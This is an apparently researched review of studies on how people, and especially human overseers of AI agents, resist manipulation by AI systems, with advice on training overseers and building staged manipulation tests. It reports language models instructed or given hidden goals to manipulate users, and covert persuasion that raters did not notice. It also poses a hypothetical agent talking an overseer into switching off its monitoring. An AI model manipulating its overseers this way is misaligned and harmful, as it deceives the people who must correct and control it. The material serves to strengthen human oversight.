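| Topic | Information cards | Model with a hidden goal | Model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

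In the policy conversations, the model with explicit instructions used manipulative techniques in 30.3% of its replies, compared with 8.8% for the other version. Participants barely seemed to notice the difference, rating the two versions 4.24 and 4.25 out of 5 for helpfulness, and 3.50 and 3.70 for balance. An overseer who judged the system by how helpful it seemed would have had almost no warning of the manipulation.

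People's actions changed less than their stated views. After the finance conversations, about 61% of participants staked a small bonus on their chosen investment strategy, compared with 52% of those who had read the cards. In policy and health, the model made no significant difference to whether people gave up money. The sums were tiny, but the gap between views and actions is a reason not to assume that everyone whose opinion changes would act on it. But an overseer can easily act on a changed opinion, because approving a request takes one click.

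Results also varied by country, with outcomes in India differing significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. In policy and health, Indian participants were more likely to commit to an action even though their existing beliefs strengthened less often. An employer with offices in several countries therefore can't assume that a test of resistance developed in one will work the same way in another.

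Akbulut and colleagues asked participants about their AI literacy and how capable they felt with AI only after the conversations, so those answers can't show what a rating made beforehand would predict. A general claim to be hard to manipulate also implies resistance across topics, but each topic had its own participants, so the studies can't show whether someone who resists manipulation about investments also resists it about health.

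### Resistant people and lucky ones

In each of these experiments, some people changed their minds and others didn't. Much of this variation could be luck, so those who didn't change their minds may not be resistant.

In the financial scenarios in the trial by Sabour and colleagues, 38 people each had three conversations with the plain manipulative assistant. If all 38 were equally easy to manipulate, with a 61% chance of making a harmful move in each conversation, about two of them would still make no harmful moves, and about nine would make one every time. An employer who saw only the results might hire one of the two and conclude that she was unusually good at resisting manipulation.

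Luck also hides real relationships. Suppose that people do differ, and that their chances of giving in vary around an average p with variance v. If each person faces n attempts, the correlation between the share of attempts that succeed and the person's real chance of giving in is:

√( v / (v + (p(1 − p) − v)/n) )

With an average of 61%, a standard deviation of 15 percentage points between people and three attempts each, this comes to about 0.49, so a self-rating whose true correlation with resistance was 0.30 would show a correlation of only about 0.15. Some of the weak results above may reflect how briefly the researchers observed each person, as well as how little people know about themselves.

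Resistance may also depend heavily on the situation. In *When LLMs Manipulate*, Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues (2026) gave 120 people twelve tasks with manipulative and neutral AI responses, and found that appeals to authority affected them more than appeals to the common good. They suggest that vulnerability isn't necessarily a fixed trait. However, their main measure combines compliance, trust and emotional reaction, and differences between average responses don't show whether the same people gave in each time. If a person's resistance does vary a lot between situations, a single general rating can't describe it well.

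### From volunteers to working overseers

The participants in these experiments were students, crowd workers and other volunteers, not working overseers such as auditors examining logs or engineers approving an agent's actions. None of the researchers asked participants beforehand how hard they were to manipulate and then checked the answers against their behaviour. They therefore have not yet measured the validity coefficient an employer would need, between self-rated resistance and performance as an overseer.

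Crowd workers are probably a fair stand-in for paid raters who compare a model's answers, but they are a worse one for specialists. The financial scenarios in the trial by Sabour and colleagues needed little expertise, and the products had no brand names, so participants could rely on little except the descriptions and the assistant. An auditor can open the log, ask a colleague or take another day. If she knows the subject, more of her initial judgements will be right, and the results from Jones and colleagues suggest that confidence protects people mainly when their initial judgement is right.

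Low stakes could bias the results in either direction. Participants who chose for an imaginary user lost nothing by following bad advice, and an overseer reviewing a real payment may be more careful. But real stakes also bring deadlines and blame, which a manipulative system can exploit. The overseer may not bear the loss herself either, so her position partly resembles that of the participants.

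Another difference is time, since an overseer may work with the same system for months. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) describes a field experiment with 3,160 people recruited to use a chatbot platform. For eight weeks, some of them had a chatbot that argued against their view of universal basic income (a regular state payment to everyone), but only when the subject could come up without arousing suspicion. Their views shifted by 0.034 standard deviations. A single openly persuasive conversation shifted other users' views by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much.

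Short experiments in which a model argues its case at length may thus overstate the effect of covert influence in ordinary use. But the chatbot in the field experiment had to wait for a suitable moment to bring up basic income, and its users had no decision to make about it. A system that asks an overseer for permission raises the subject itself and needs to change only one decision.

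## Whether confidence makes a person easier to exploit

An employer who learns that self-ratings barely predict resistance may still wonder whether to avoid very confident candidates or train overseers to be less sure of themselves. Neither step helps unless confidence itself makes people easier to exploit. Weak correlations can't show whether it does, because they are based on comparisons between different people, and the employer needs to know how the same person's resistance would change if her confidence rose or fell. The overconfidence of fraud victims doesn't show this either, since they may have encountered more scams.

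In a clean experiment, researchers would raise the confidence of randomly chosen participants without changing their skill, then try to manipulate all the participants. Researchers have seldom managed this, because whatever changes people's confidence usually also teaches them something or makes them more wary.

### Showing people that they have been fooled

Sagarin, Cialdini and colleagues (2002) came close to lowering people's confidence on purpose. Their three studies, summarised in the Stanford Center on Longevity's *Dispelling the Illusion of Invulnerability*, tested whether a short written lesson could help people resist deceptive adverts without putting them off honest ones.

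The lesson concerned appeals to authority, which can be legitimate, as when an advert quotes a real expert on her own subject, or illegitimate, as when it dresses an actor up as an expert. After the lesson in Study 1, illegitimate adverts became less persuasive and legitimate ones more persuasive. That looks like a gain in sensitivity, because people who had only become more suspicious would have rejected more of both kinds. In Study 2, the benefit extended to adverts that the lesson hadn't covered, lasted over time and appeared outside the laboratory.

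Study 3 dealt with the belief that only other people fall for deceptive adverts. The researchers had some participants judge such an advert, then pointed out that anyone who had found it convincing had just been fooled. They told other participants only that people are vulnerable to these adverts. The participants who had seen their own mistake resisted most. Sagarin and colleagues concluded that people resist best when they see that a source is trying to manipulate them unfairly and accept that it could succeed with them personally.

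This is the best evidence that a feeling of invulnerability does harm. It also fits the earlier finding, by some of the same researchers, that people who thought themselves invulnerable to advertising were less likely to resist it. But besides lowering her confidence, showing someone her own mistake gives her a memorable example of the trick, and the embarrassment may make her read the next advert more carefully. To separate these effects, researchers would need another group that studied the same example, but in which someone else was fooled.

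The participants had also learned how to tell good appeals from bad ones. An overseer who learns only that she is easy to fool has no rule for telling them apart, and might refuse everything or defer to whoever sounds most confident.

### Confident people and opposing arguments

Confidence can also get people into trouble by leading them to listen to opposing arguments. In *The Role of Defensive Confidence in Preference for Proattitudinal Information*, Albarracín and Mitchell (2004) studied defensive confidence, the belief that one can successfully defend one's opinions against attack. They measured it with 12 statements that people rate from 1 to 5, such as "I could stand by my ideas in front of anybody". In two samples with a total of 376 students, the average answer to every statement was on the confident side of the midpoint.

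People who doubt they can defend their opinions may avoid people and articles that disagree with them. More confident people have less reason to avoid them, so they hear more opposing arguments, including some good ones. In Studies 3 and 4, people with more defensive confidence had a weaker preference for information that agreed with them. In Study 5, participants received the information they had asked for, and the more confident ones were more likely to change their minds.

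Confidence can make a person easier to exploit even if confident people are better at arguing back. Suppose an unsure person reads two articles that oppose her view and moves 5 points on a 100-point scale for each, or 10 points in all. A confident person moves only 3 points per article but reads six of them, so she moves 18 points.

Now suppose that both people work as overseers and must read the same four arguments from an AI system. The unsure person moves 20 points and the confident one only 12. Confidence did harm in the first case because each person chose how much to read. Overseers mostly don't have that choice, although they may still decide how long to keep talking to a system after hearing its arguments.

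Changing one's mind after hearing the other side isn't necessarily a failure. Albarracín and Mitchell expected people with more defensive confidence to change their minds more when the opposing arguments were strong, and an overseer should sometimes accept strong arguments. They also expected these people to have higher self-esteem and to enjoy thinking more, so confidence may not be the only difference between them and others.

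*How Confidence in Prior Attitudes, Social Tag Popularity, and Source Credibility Shape Confirmation Bias*, a randomised study in Germany, examined how people choose blog posts about treatments for mental illness. People with low confidence in their existing views tended to choose posts that agreed with them. When the sources were credible, these people's existing opinions also became more extreme. An unsure overseer who reads only the evidence for her first impression might be hard to manipulate into changing her mind, but also hard to correct when she is wrong.

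People can also misjudge which kinds of influence to fear. Albarracín and Mitchell cite work by Wilson and colleagues (1998) in which participants were unwilling to receive subliminal messages (ones too brief to notice) but willing to receive ordinary persuasive messages, which they expected to resist. Ordinary messages are in fact more effective. An overseer might similarly watch for hidden code in a system's output but pay little attention to the system's friendly explanation.

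### Beliefs that nobody has attacked

McGuire (1961), by contrast, argued in *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs* that people become vulnerable because they have heard too few opposing arguments. In his view, people avoid arguments against what they believe and so become very sure of beliefs they have never had to defend. He compared them to someone raised in a germ-free environment, who seems healthy but has no immunity. By this analogy, hearing a weak form of the opposing argument should protect them as a vaccine would.

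An overseer might firmly believe that an AI agent should never switch off its own monitoring only because nobody has given her a reason to doubt it. If an agent then says that the monitoring tool is causing the fault she has been trying to fix, she may have no answer ready.

McGuire tested the idea on 168 students at the University of Illinois, using four health beliefs that almost everyone there accepted, such as that people should brush their teeth after every meal. Some students read a supportive message, which gave two arguments for the belief. Others read a refutation, which mentioned two arguments against the belief and rebutted them, or read both. Most then read an attack on the belief, which used either the arguments they had seen rebutted or new ones. McGuire told the students he was testing their ability to pick out the main point of a passage.

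The table gives average agreement with the beliefs on a 15-point scale, for students who read any defence before the attack.

| What students read first | No attack | Attack using the rebutted arguments | Attack using new arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.44 | – | 9.94 |
| Support only | 13.48 | – | 10.54 |
| Refutation only | 11.30 | 12.16 | 9.96 |
| Both (average of the two orders) | 12.62 | 11.51 | 11.25 |

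How firmly students stated a belief was a poor guide to how well it would survive an attack. Those who had read only supportive arguments agreed most strongly beforehand, at 13.48, but fell to 10.54 after an attack, which was not significantly better than having no preparation. Students who had read only the refutation agreed less strongly to begin with, but their agreement barely changed when they met the same arguments again.

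Students who had read only refutations were no more resistant to new arguments than students who had read nothing, averaging 9.96 and 9.94 respectively. An overseer who has practised answering five manipulative arguments may therefore be no better prepared for a sixth. Students who had read both refutations and supporting arguments did better, averaging 11.25. McGuire had predicted this because he thought the refutations would show students that their belief was open to attack, and so make them take the supporting arguments seriously. But these students had also read twice as much, which could explain their higher average.

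One of his other predictions failed, which counts against the idea that complacency was the problem. If people use supporting arguments only once they realise that their belief is vulnerable, those arguments should work better after an attack than before it, but the order made almost no difference. The questionnaire measured how much students agreed with each belief, not how invulnerable they thought it was. So the experiment is good evidence for preparing people with counterarguments, but weaker evidence that confidence had made them vulnerable.

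### Where confidence helps

Someone who trusts her own judgement is more likely to argue back. *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion*, a review, lists asserting one's confidence among the ways that people resist a message. It associates this strategy with people who are reluctant to change, and challenging the message or its source with people who worry about deception. An overseer needs to challenge the message or its source, because believing that nobody can persuade her might help her stand firm but won't help her find the false statement in a system's explanation.

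Tormala and Petty (2002) found that people who resist an attack can become more certain of their original view, provided they think the attack was strong. If that certainty makes them harder to persuade, resisting one attack helps them resist the next. But an overseer can judge her resistance only by the attempts she notices. After refusing ten clumsy requests, she may feel sure that she can spot manipulation, and an eleventh that deceives her will not reduce that certainty because she does not know it happened.

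In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, participants who were surer of a correct answer were harder to talk out of it. In the trial by Sabour and colleagues, participants with lower self-esteem tended to make worse financial choices, although this result may have been due to chance.

Self-doubt can lead people to defer to an AI system. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 34 people aged 18 to 29 about 11 scenarios, each with a manipulative reply and a neutral one. They did not tell participants in advance that one reply was manipulative. Thirty-one participants recognised unrequested product recommendations as manipulative, but only 17 recognised excessive flattery.

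A few participants missed the manipulation because they doubted their own judgement or trusted the system too much. One, who rated her understanding of AI at 1 out of 5, said of a reply that flattered the user about their IQ, "I would immediately assume that the AI is right". Another, who rated herself at 2, took a possibly biased suggestion as objective fact.

The second candidate could have the same weakness if his modesty means he believes whatever a system tells him. But these are only a few interviews, and across the whole group, Shi and colleagues found no clear or consistent link between self-rated AI literacy and recognising manipulation. The participants were also commenting on someone else's conversation, so we don't know how they would have acted in their own.

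### Courses that make people surer and more suspicious

Training experiments can show what happens when confidence rises. In *Navigating the Rise in Non-Institutional Digital Fraud*, Byrne, Putman and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 780 people in Nigeria, most of them small-business owners, to receive no lesson, a general warning about fraud, a list of seven warning signs, or the same list with worked examples. The longest lesson took 25 minutes. Participants then judged 20 invented messages, half of them fraudulent, and rated their confidence in each answer.

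None of the lessons measurably improved accuracy, but the two fuller ones raised confidence by about 3 to 5%. Only the increase from the lesson with examples was statistically significant. People who took that lesson also recognised about 5 percentage points fewer of the genuine messages, although this result was borderline. The experiment was too small to detect gains in overall accuracy below about 5%, so the lessons may have helped slightly.

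The groups also differed by chance in their share of women, which was 65% among people who had no lesson and 41 to 45% among the others. Men tended to report more confidence, so a simple comparison would have exaggerated the effect of the lessons, but Byrne and colleagues adjusted for gender.

Four weeks later, participants who had received any of the lessons could identify more warning signs of fraud than those who had received none, but this knowledge didn't measurably help them tell real messages from false ones.

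A larger experiment in Kenya shows more clearly how a course can leave overall accuracy unchanged. Kubilay, Raiber and colleagues (2023), in *Can you spot a scam?*, showed 1,000 people 12 text messages based on real scams and real official messages. Halfway through, a randomly chosen half spent about a minute reading common tips, such as watching for spelling mistakes, unknown senders and shortened links. Among participants who weren't paid for correct answers, the tips raised the share of scams they recognised by 8 percentage points and lowered the share of genuine messages they recognised by 9. Paying people for correct answers made little difference.

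The published averages give a rough estimate of sensitivity (d′). Without tips or payment, participants flagged 69% of scams and 29% of genuine messages, so d′ = z(0.69) − z(0.29) ≈ 1.05. Adding the estimated effects of the tips raises these rates to 77% and 38%, which leaves d′ almost unchanged at about 1.04 but moves response bias (c) from 0.03 to −0.22. The tips made participants more likely to call any message a scam, but no better at telling scams from genuine messages.

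Overall accuracy still rose by about 2 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The mix of messages could explain the entire rise, because each half of the test contained four scams and two genuine messages. An employer who trains overseers and then tests them mainly on manipulative requests would see a similar improvement even if the course only taught them to refuse more often.

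Average confidence rose by 0.12 on a five-point scale. Kubilay and colleagues found suggestive evidence that increases in confidence accompanied improvements in performance, so some participants may have had good reason to feel surer. More worryingly, after reading the tips, people were no less confident about genuine messages, even though they misjudged more of them.

*Spot the Scam* (Alberts, Espiritu and Castel, 2026) tested 106 younger and 108 older adults in the United States. Participants judged 24 emails before training and 24 new ones afterwards, half of them scams each time. One group read about the common features of scam emails, a second read the same material and then practised by clicking on suspicious parts of real scams, and a control group got no instruction. No group became measurably better or worse at telling scams from genuine emails, but both trained groups became more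 suspicious and more confident. Both age groups showed these increases, though among older adults the increase in suspicion was clearer than the increase in confidence.

At the start, participants had also rated how confident they were, from 0 to 10, that they could identify a scam. Adding this rating to the statistical model did not significantly improve its predictions of who judged the emails correctly.

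| Training | Change in deceptive messages recognised | Change in honest messages recognised | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrne and colleagues: seven signs with examples | +3 points (not significant) | −5 points (borderline) | +0.26 |
| Kubilay and colleagues: tips, no payment | +8 points | −9 points | +0.12 |
| Alberts and colleagues: reading only | +6 points (not significant) | −6 points (not significant) | +0.49 |
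| Alberts and colleagues: reading and practice | +11 points | −13 points | +0.43 |

The first two rows compare trained people with untrained ones, and the last two compare people before and after training. The studies used different confidence scales, so the sizes in the last column aren't comparable.

After the practice course, participants recognised 81% of scams but only 46% of legitimate emails. In an inbox with 10 scams among 1,000 emails, they would catch about one more scam than before the course but raise about 130 more false alarms. Alberts and colleagues think the extra caution could be useful, and it could be if missing a scam does well over a hundred times as much harm as a false alarm. That may be true of a request to delete a database, but probably not of a request to rename a file.

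Some honest messages look suspicious because they share features with dishonest ones. Two of the four official messages in the Kenyan test contained a feature that the tips warned against, and these were the ones people misjudged more often after reading the tips. An honest AI agent will also sound urgent when a server really is failing, so overseers who learn that urgency is a sign of manipulation may refuse the most important requests.

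### Whether surer people check less

Trained participants felt more confident, but their sensitivity was not measurably lower. If confidence directly made people easier to deceive, the courses should have reduced sensitivity. The lessons might have improved people's skill just enough to hide some harm from confidence, but the results don't require that explanation.

These experiments are a poor test of complacency, however, because participants had to look at every message and give an answer. At work, an overseer decides whether to open the log, ask a colleague or just approve, and too much confidence could lead them to approve without checking.

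There are reasons to expect confidence to make a person easier to exploit. *Affirmation, confidence and persuasion* builds on findings that people become easier to persuade after affirming themselves, for instance by thinking about their own good qualities. It proposes that affirmation raises confidence and that confident people examine a message less thoroughly. If so, affirmation should make people more persuadable mainly when the arguments are weak, because careful readers would notice the flaws. Byrne and colleagues also cite research in which confidence led to complacency and less effort, and research in which some doubt made people try harder. They note, however, that confidence usually goes with better performance.

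In Byrne and colleagues' study, people who had read the list of seven signs came to trust digital financial services about 0.2 standard deviations more, and said they were more likely to use banks in future. Byrne and colleagues suggest that participants felt better able to filter out fraud. If that's right, confidence could also make people easier to exploit because those who wrongly think they can spot a fraud may deal with more strangers, much as people with high defensive confidence hear more opposing arguments. But participants only reported their intentions, and using a bank is usually sensible.

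The available measures don't show that confident people check less. In the Kenyan experiment, the tips raised confidence without reducing the time people spent judging the messages. The Sydney students who rated themselves better at detecting phishing asked for more information slightly more often than the others.

The evidence best fits the view that confidence is harmful when it leads people to check less or take more risks, and is otherwise harmless or even useful. This explains why Sagarin and colleagues could increase resistance by showing people that they had been fooled, and why people in the training studies could become more confident without getting worse at telling deceptive messages from honest ones. But the view is still partly conjecture, because researchers have not yet shown that raising overseers' confidence makes them open fewer logs and approve more bad requests.

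### Training overseers

If confident overseers are easier to exploit because they skip checks, an employer can require the checks without changing how confident anyone feels. Suppose overseers catch 90% of manipulative requests when they open the log and 40% when they don't. A confident overseer who opens it for 30% of requests would catch 55% overall, and an unsure one who opens it for 80% would catch 80%. If the employer required both to open it every time, both would catch 90%. Opening the log takes time, so the rule may be practical only for requests that could do serious damage.

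Training could then focus on what to look for. The studies by Sagarin and colleagues suggest letting overseers make a mistake in an exercise, showing them how the manipulation worked, and giving them a rule for telling it from honest persuasion. Showing an honest version of the same request beside the manipulative one would probably help. One person Shi and colleagues interviewed found an assistant's praise for a user who stopped their medication heart-warming. She felt deceived only after comparing that reply with another that advised the user to talk to a doctor.

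McGuire's results suggest that it helps to explain the reasons for a rule as well as rebut arguments against it. An overseer who knows only why one excuse for switching off the monitoring is false may accept a different excuse. If she also understands what the monitoring is for, she can ask whether anything else would serve that purpose under the agent's proposal.

To judge whether a course worked, the employer needs to measure how many manipulative and how many honest requests overseers flag before and after it, and preferably compare them with colleagues who haven't taken it yet. Asking trainees whether they feel better prepared would have made the Nigerian lessons look successful, and counting only the scams people caught would have done the same for the American practice course.

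An exercise designed to humble people could also backfire with those who already doubt themselves. An overseer who tends to assume the system is right needs to practice refusing bad requests and be told when she was right to refuse. She also needs to know that her manager will support a reasonable refusal, even if the request turns out to have been honest.

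## Testing candidates with staged manipulation

An employer who can't learn much from what candidates say about their resistance to manipulation can test it instead. In a staged manipulation test, a candidate works through realistic cases with an AI adviser that is sometimes deliberately manipulative and sometimes honest. The test takes hours to run and much longer to build, so it is only worthwhile if people who resist manipulation in the test also resist it on the job.

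### Whether the same people resist each time

If resistance is a stable trait, people who resist manipulation on one topic will tend to resist it on other topics, against other tactics and on other days. Researchers have mostly studied these three kinds of consistency separately, and often with something other than manipulative AI.

The best evidence comes from tests with many manipulation attempts in one sitting. In the phishing test by Kleitman and colleagues, internal consistency (how well people's results on different emails agree) was 0.80 for the 20 phishing emails and 0.81 for the 20 genuine ones. Students who fell for one phishing email therefore tended to fall for others, even though the emails differed in topic, intended reader and urgency.

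Some of that consistency probably reflects general suspicion, since students who did better on phishing emails tended to do worse on genuine ones. A rough estimate from the published figures suggests that the test measures suspicion more reliably than the ability to tell the two kinds of email apart. Subtracting a student's accuracy on genuine emails from their accuracy on phishing emails gives an approximate measure of suspicion, with a reliability of about 0.85. Adding the two scores gives an approximate measure of the ability to tell them apart, with a reliability of about 0.73.

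People may also differ consistently in how much they follow others. *Strategies for integrating disparate social information* uses a task in which people estimate the number of animals in a picture, see three other people's estimates and then estimate again. The score is the distance a person moves divided by the distance between their first estimate and the others' average, so 0 means ignoring the others and 1 means adopting their average. The paper describes the task as a reliable measure of how much individuals use social information. But the other people's estimates are honest, so a low score could reflect stubbornness rather than resistance to manipulation.

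There is less evidence that resistance carries over between tactics or topics, because the experiments with manipulative AI described earlier don't show whether the same people resisted each time.

Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, argues against treating resilience as a trait. Liu defines resilience as how well someone performs a given task under a given challenge, so a person can be resilient in one task and vulnerable in another. The paper re-analyses five experiments, with 1,074 people in total, in which an AI system gave some bad advice. The analysis doesn't compare the same people across tasks, so the argument rests on the definition rather than a finding. The systems were also unreliable rather than manipulative.

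An employer could investigate the question by giving existing staff, say 50 overseers, two versions of a test, on different topics and two weeks apart. If their scores correlated at 0.5, the true correlation would probably be between about 0.26 and 0.68. That would be good evidence of a general tendency but wouldn't show how strong it is. Until someone does this, it is safest to assume that a result applies only to work much like that in the test.

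### A questionnaire as a shortcut

A questionnaire would be far cheaper. The best-developed one is the Susceptibility to Persuasion scale, which Jones and colleagues used in their experiments. Modic, Anderson and Palomäki built it mainly to predict who complies with scams (*We will make you like our research*, 2018). They took more than 130 questions from established questionnaires on characteristics such as self-control, sensation seeking, need for consistency and responsiveness to social pressure. They gave these to 779 online workers, most born in India or the United States, and then cut the set to 54 questions in ten groups.

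These questions concern habits and preferences, which people can probably report more accurately than how hard they are to fool. The answers were also very consistent (internal consistency was 0.96 for the initial set), but consistent answers don't necessarily predict behaviour. Modic and colleagues compared scores with people's own reports of finding scams believable, responding to them and losing money, and those reports leave out any scam the victim never noticed.

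Jones and colleagues tested this more strictly by observing whether people gave in, and they found only a small relationship. Apart from need for cognition, giving in was most clearly linked to a favourable attitude to advertising and a tendency to act without thinking ahead, but neither link was statistically significant after correction for the number of characteristics tested. Applicants could also guess many of the answers an employer would prefer. The scale might help researchers study groups, but it can't replace testing candidates.

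Subject knowledge isn't a substitute either. Jones and colleagues found that participants who rated themselves more expert in physics, logic or probability gave more correct answers at first, but were no harder to talk out of them.

### Staged deception in other jobs

Airports already test baggage screeners with staged threats. Software called threat image projection inserts pictures of weapons or explosives into X-ray images of real bags, records whether the screener spots them, and then reveals that the threat was fake. Screeners know that fake threats exist but not when the next one will appear. Each one takes only seconds, so an airport can collect many results for each screener over several months. False alarms are harder to score, because nobody knows for certain that an ordinary bag is harmless until someone searches it.

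Many employers send their own staff fake phishing emails and record who clicks and who reports the message. These simulations test people while they are busy with other work, which is hard to reproduce in a laboratory. But each person may receive only a few fake emails a year, and some are much more convincing than others. The simulations also don't normally record how often staff reject genuine messages. In the laboratory test by Kleitman and colleagues, students kept 26% of the phishing emails and trashed 22% of the genuine ones.

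Neither method involves a conversation, but the Gudjonsson Suggestibility Scales come closer to one. Gísli Guðjónsson, a forensic psychologist, developed them in the 1980s to assess how easily witnesses and suspects give way under questioning. An examiner presents the exercise as a memory test, reads out a short story and asks 20 questions about it, 15 of them misleading. The examiner then firmly tells the person that they have made mistakes, whether or not they have, and repeats the questions. The "yield" score counts how many misleading questions the person went along with the first time, and the "shift" score counts how many answers they changed after the criticism.

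A staged test for overseers could keep the same two scores. A candidate who immediately accepts a false explanation needs to learn how to check explanations, while one who sees through it but gives in when the system insists needs practice in refusing. Someone who remembers little of Guðjónsson's story may accept more misleading suggestions about it, just as an overseer who doesn't understand a log may accept a false account of it. The test therefore has to measure how well candidates understand the material before anyone tries to influence them.

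### Writing the cases

The cases should come from the job. Someone who will approve an AI agent's actions should see requests to delete files, send payments and change access rights, and have the tools they would use at work, including the log. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, warns that unrealistic tasks and participants without relevant expertise can make results misleading. It also notes that researchers have paid more attention to people who rely on AI too much than to people who reject good advice.

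Each case needs a correct answer that the employer can defend. Kubilay and colleagues started with real messages that Kenyans had received. Two research associates independently classified 516 of them as scams or official messages, and a third classified those they disagreed on. The team then tested 20 ambiguous messages on 39 people and kept 12. An employer could do the same with old requests, using experienced overseers to judge them.

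Every request should have an honest version and a manipulative version, like the two requests to restart a server in the opening section. For each request, some candidates see the honest version and the others see the manipulative one. If candidates do worse on the manipulative version, the difficulty of the request can't be the reason.

Some manipulative messages should push the candidate to approve work that ought to be refused, and others should push the candidate to refuse sound work. Otherwise a candidate could pass by refusing everything.

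The messages also need a range of tactics. Akbulut and colleagues looked for eight in their model's replies, including appeals to guilt and fear, false promises, pressure to conform, false urgency and attempts to make people doubt their own perception. The messages should also include flattery, which was the only tactic in the model's first message that predicted success in the experiments by Jones and colleagues. The odds of persuasion were about 2.5 times as high when the model used it. The researchers didn't assign flattery at random, so it may not have caused the difference, but a test that used only threats and deadlines would miss people who are susceptible mainly to flattery.

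The adviser should be able to reply to candidates, because those who can ignore a written message may still be swayed in conversation. In one experiment, Jones and colleagues showed some participants a single line claiming to give the correct answer and let others talk to the model. On the question each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, 17% of those who read the line switched to the wrong answer, compared with 42% of those who talked to the model.

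### Including a neutral assistant

People also make mistakes when nobody is manipulating them, as the neutral group in the trial by Sabour and colleagues did. A staged test therefore needs some cases with a neutral assistant, which answers questions without pushing for any decision.

Suppose two candidates each have 20 conversations with a manipulative adviser and 20 with a neutral one, all about cases they judged correctly at first. The first candidate changes to a wrong decision in 8 of the manipulative conversations and 6 of the neutral ones, and the second does so in 7 and 1. Their totals for manipulative conversations are almost the same, but manipulation seems to account for about 2 of the first candidate's errors and 6 of the second's. The first candidate is easily confused by any discussion, so training in recognising manipulation probably wouldn't help her much.

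The neutral cases need to be as difficult as the manipulative ones. Sabour and colleagues could check this because participants had rated the options before each conversation. In the financial scenarios, the average rating of the best option was between 6.2 and 6.5 in all three groups, so no group started out rating it noticeably higher than the others did.

### What to record

The most important thing to record is the candidate's decision before they see any advice. In Liu's experiment, 258 people planned trips with advice from an AI system that was sometimes wrong. When it was wrong, average accuracy after the advice ranged from 21% to 72% across six versions of the task, but accuracy before the advice had varied in almost the same way. Overall, the bad advice lowered accuracy only from 47.3% to 45.7%. Without the earlier decisions, some versions would have seemed to make people much more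 vulnerable.

Bad advice lowered accuracy more in two other tasks, from 51% to 34% in one about art and from 51% to 44% in one about skin conditions, where the participants had dermatology experience. An employer who recorded only final decisions couldn't distinguish a candidate who gave in to bad advice from one who never knew the answer.

The test also needs the same comparison for honest advice. In the art task, people who did better when the AI system was wrong tended to do worse when it was right, with a correlation of −0.42. An employer who selected only for resistance to bad advice would partly be selecting people who ignore good advice.

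After the conversation, the candidate should choose an action, such as accepting the request, refusing it, checking the log or escalating it to a colleague. Kleitman and colleagues offered a similar choice and counted seeking more information as correct for both phishing and genuine emails. That makes sense for a single email, but someone who checked every email would get a perfect score. Their students chose this option only 7 or 8% of the time, so it probably made little difference. Applicants who discovered the scoring rule would choose it far more often. Limiting candidates' time, or requiring a final decision after each check, can prevent this.

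The employer should also ask candidates whether they think the adviser is trying to manipulate them, and score their answers separately from their behavior. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), an experiment on manipulative AI conversations, people who did better on a misinformation test flagged manipulation more often (a correlation of 0.19) but complied with it about as much as others (−0.07). One type of warning reduced compliance without increasing flagging. So people can notice manipulation and still give in, or resist it without reporting it. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants rated a consistently wrong adviser 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, but it still persuaded them in 61% of their final conversations.

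Lastly, the test should record how confident candidates are in their judgements before and after each conversation. In that same experiment, participants' average confidence on the final question rose from 21% to 76%, while accuracy went from 51% to 47%. If a candidate's confidence rises sharply but their accuracy doesn't improve, the employer shouldn't let that confidence decide which approvals get a second check.

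Judging one's own performance accurately is different from resisting manipulation. In another experiment that Liu re-analysed, people who had misjudged their scores in a reasoning task estimated them more accurately after a tutorial. But the tutorial made no measurable difference to how well people performed when the AI system misled them.

### Two candidates compared

In this invented example, candidates A and B each judge 20 manipulative and 20 honest messages.

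| | Manipulative messages flagged | Honest messages flagged | Right out of 40 | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 16 (80%) | 4 (20%) | 32 | 1.68 | 0.00 |
| Candidate B | 19 (95%) | 12 (60%) | 27 | 1.39 | −0.95 |

Candidate A's sensitivity is z(0.80) − z(0.20) = 0.84 + 0.84 = 1.68. Candidate B's is z(0.95) − z(0.60) = 1.64 − 0.25 = 1.39. Like the first candidate in the opening section, B misses fewer manipulative messages but is worse at telling them from honest ones.

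If the test had contained only manipulative messages, B would have scored higher, 19 to 16. Including honest messages lets the employer see that B would also delay more than half of the legitimate work. That may be acceptable for some jobs, but the employer should know this before choosing.

A perfect score causes a problem because z(1) is infinite. The usual solution is to add 0.5 to the number of messages flagged and 1 to the number of messages seen, for both kinds of message and for every candidate. Someone who flags 20 out of 20 then gets a rate of 20.5/21, or about 98%.

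### How many attempts are enough

A candidate who resists ten attempts out of ten looks very resistant. But someone who gives in 26% of the time still has about a 5% chance of resisting ten in a row. If a candidate resists all n attempts, the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result (the 95% upper bound) is:

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

At 95% confidence, a candidate who resists all ten staged manipulation attempts could still have a true failure rate as high as about 26%. With sixty attempts, that upper limit falls to about 5%. An office worker who ignores all four fake phishing emails sent in a year could have a true failure rate as high as 53%.

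Short tests are also poor at ranking people. A test's reliability is the correlation one would expect between scores on two equivalent versions of it. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of a test with k items if a single item has a reliability of r:

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

A reliability of 0.10 for one item is plausible. The reliability of a single attempt is also about 0.10 in the earlier example, where people gave in 61% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points between people. Each email in the phishing test was somewhat more reliable, at about 0.17, calculated from the test's internal consistency of 0.80 for 20 emails.

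| Attempts | Highest plausible failure rate if the candidate resists all of them | Reliability if one item has 0.10 | Reliability if one item has 0.17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 45% | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 26% | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| 20 | 14% | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| 40 | 7% | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| 60 | 5% | 0.87 | 0.92 |

Kleitman and colleagues think short tests explain some contradictory findings in phishing research. In one earlier study, people more open to new experiences were better at detecting phishing, and in another they were worse. Researchers had often tested people with only one phishing email, which isn't enough to measure a consistent tendency.

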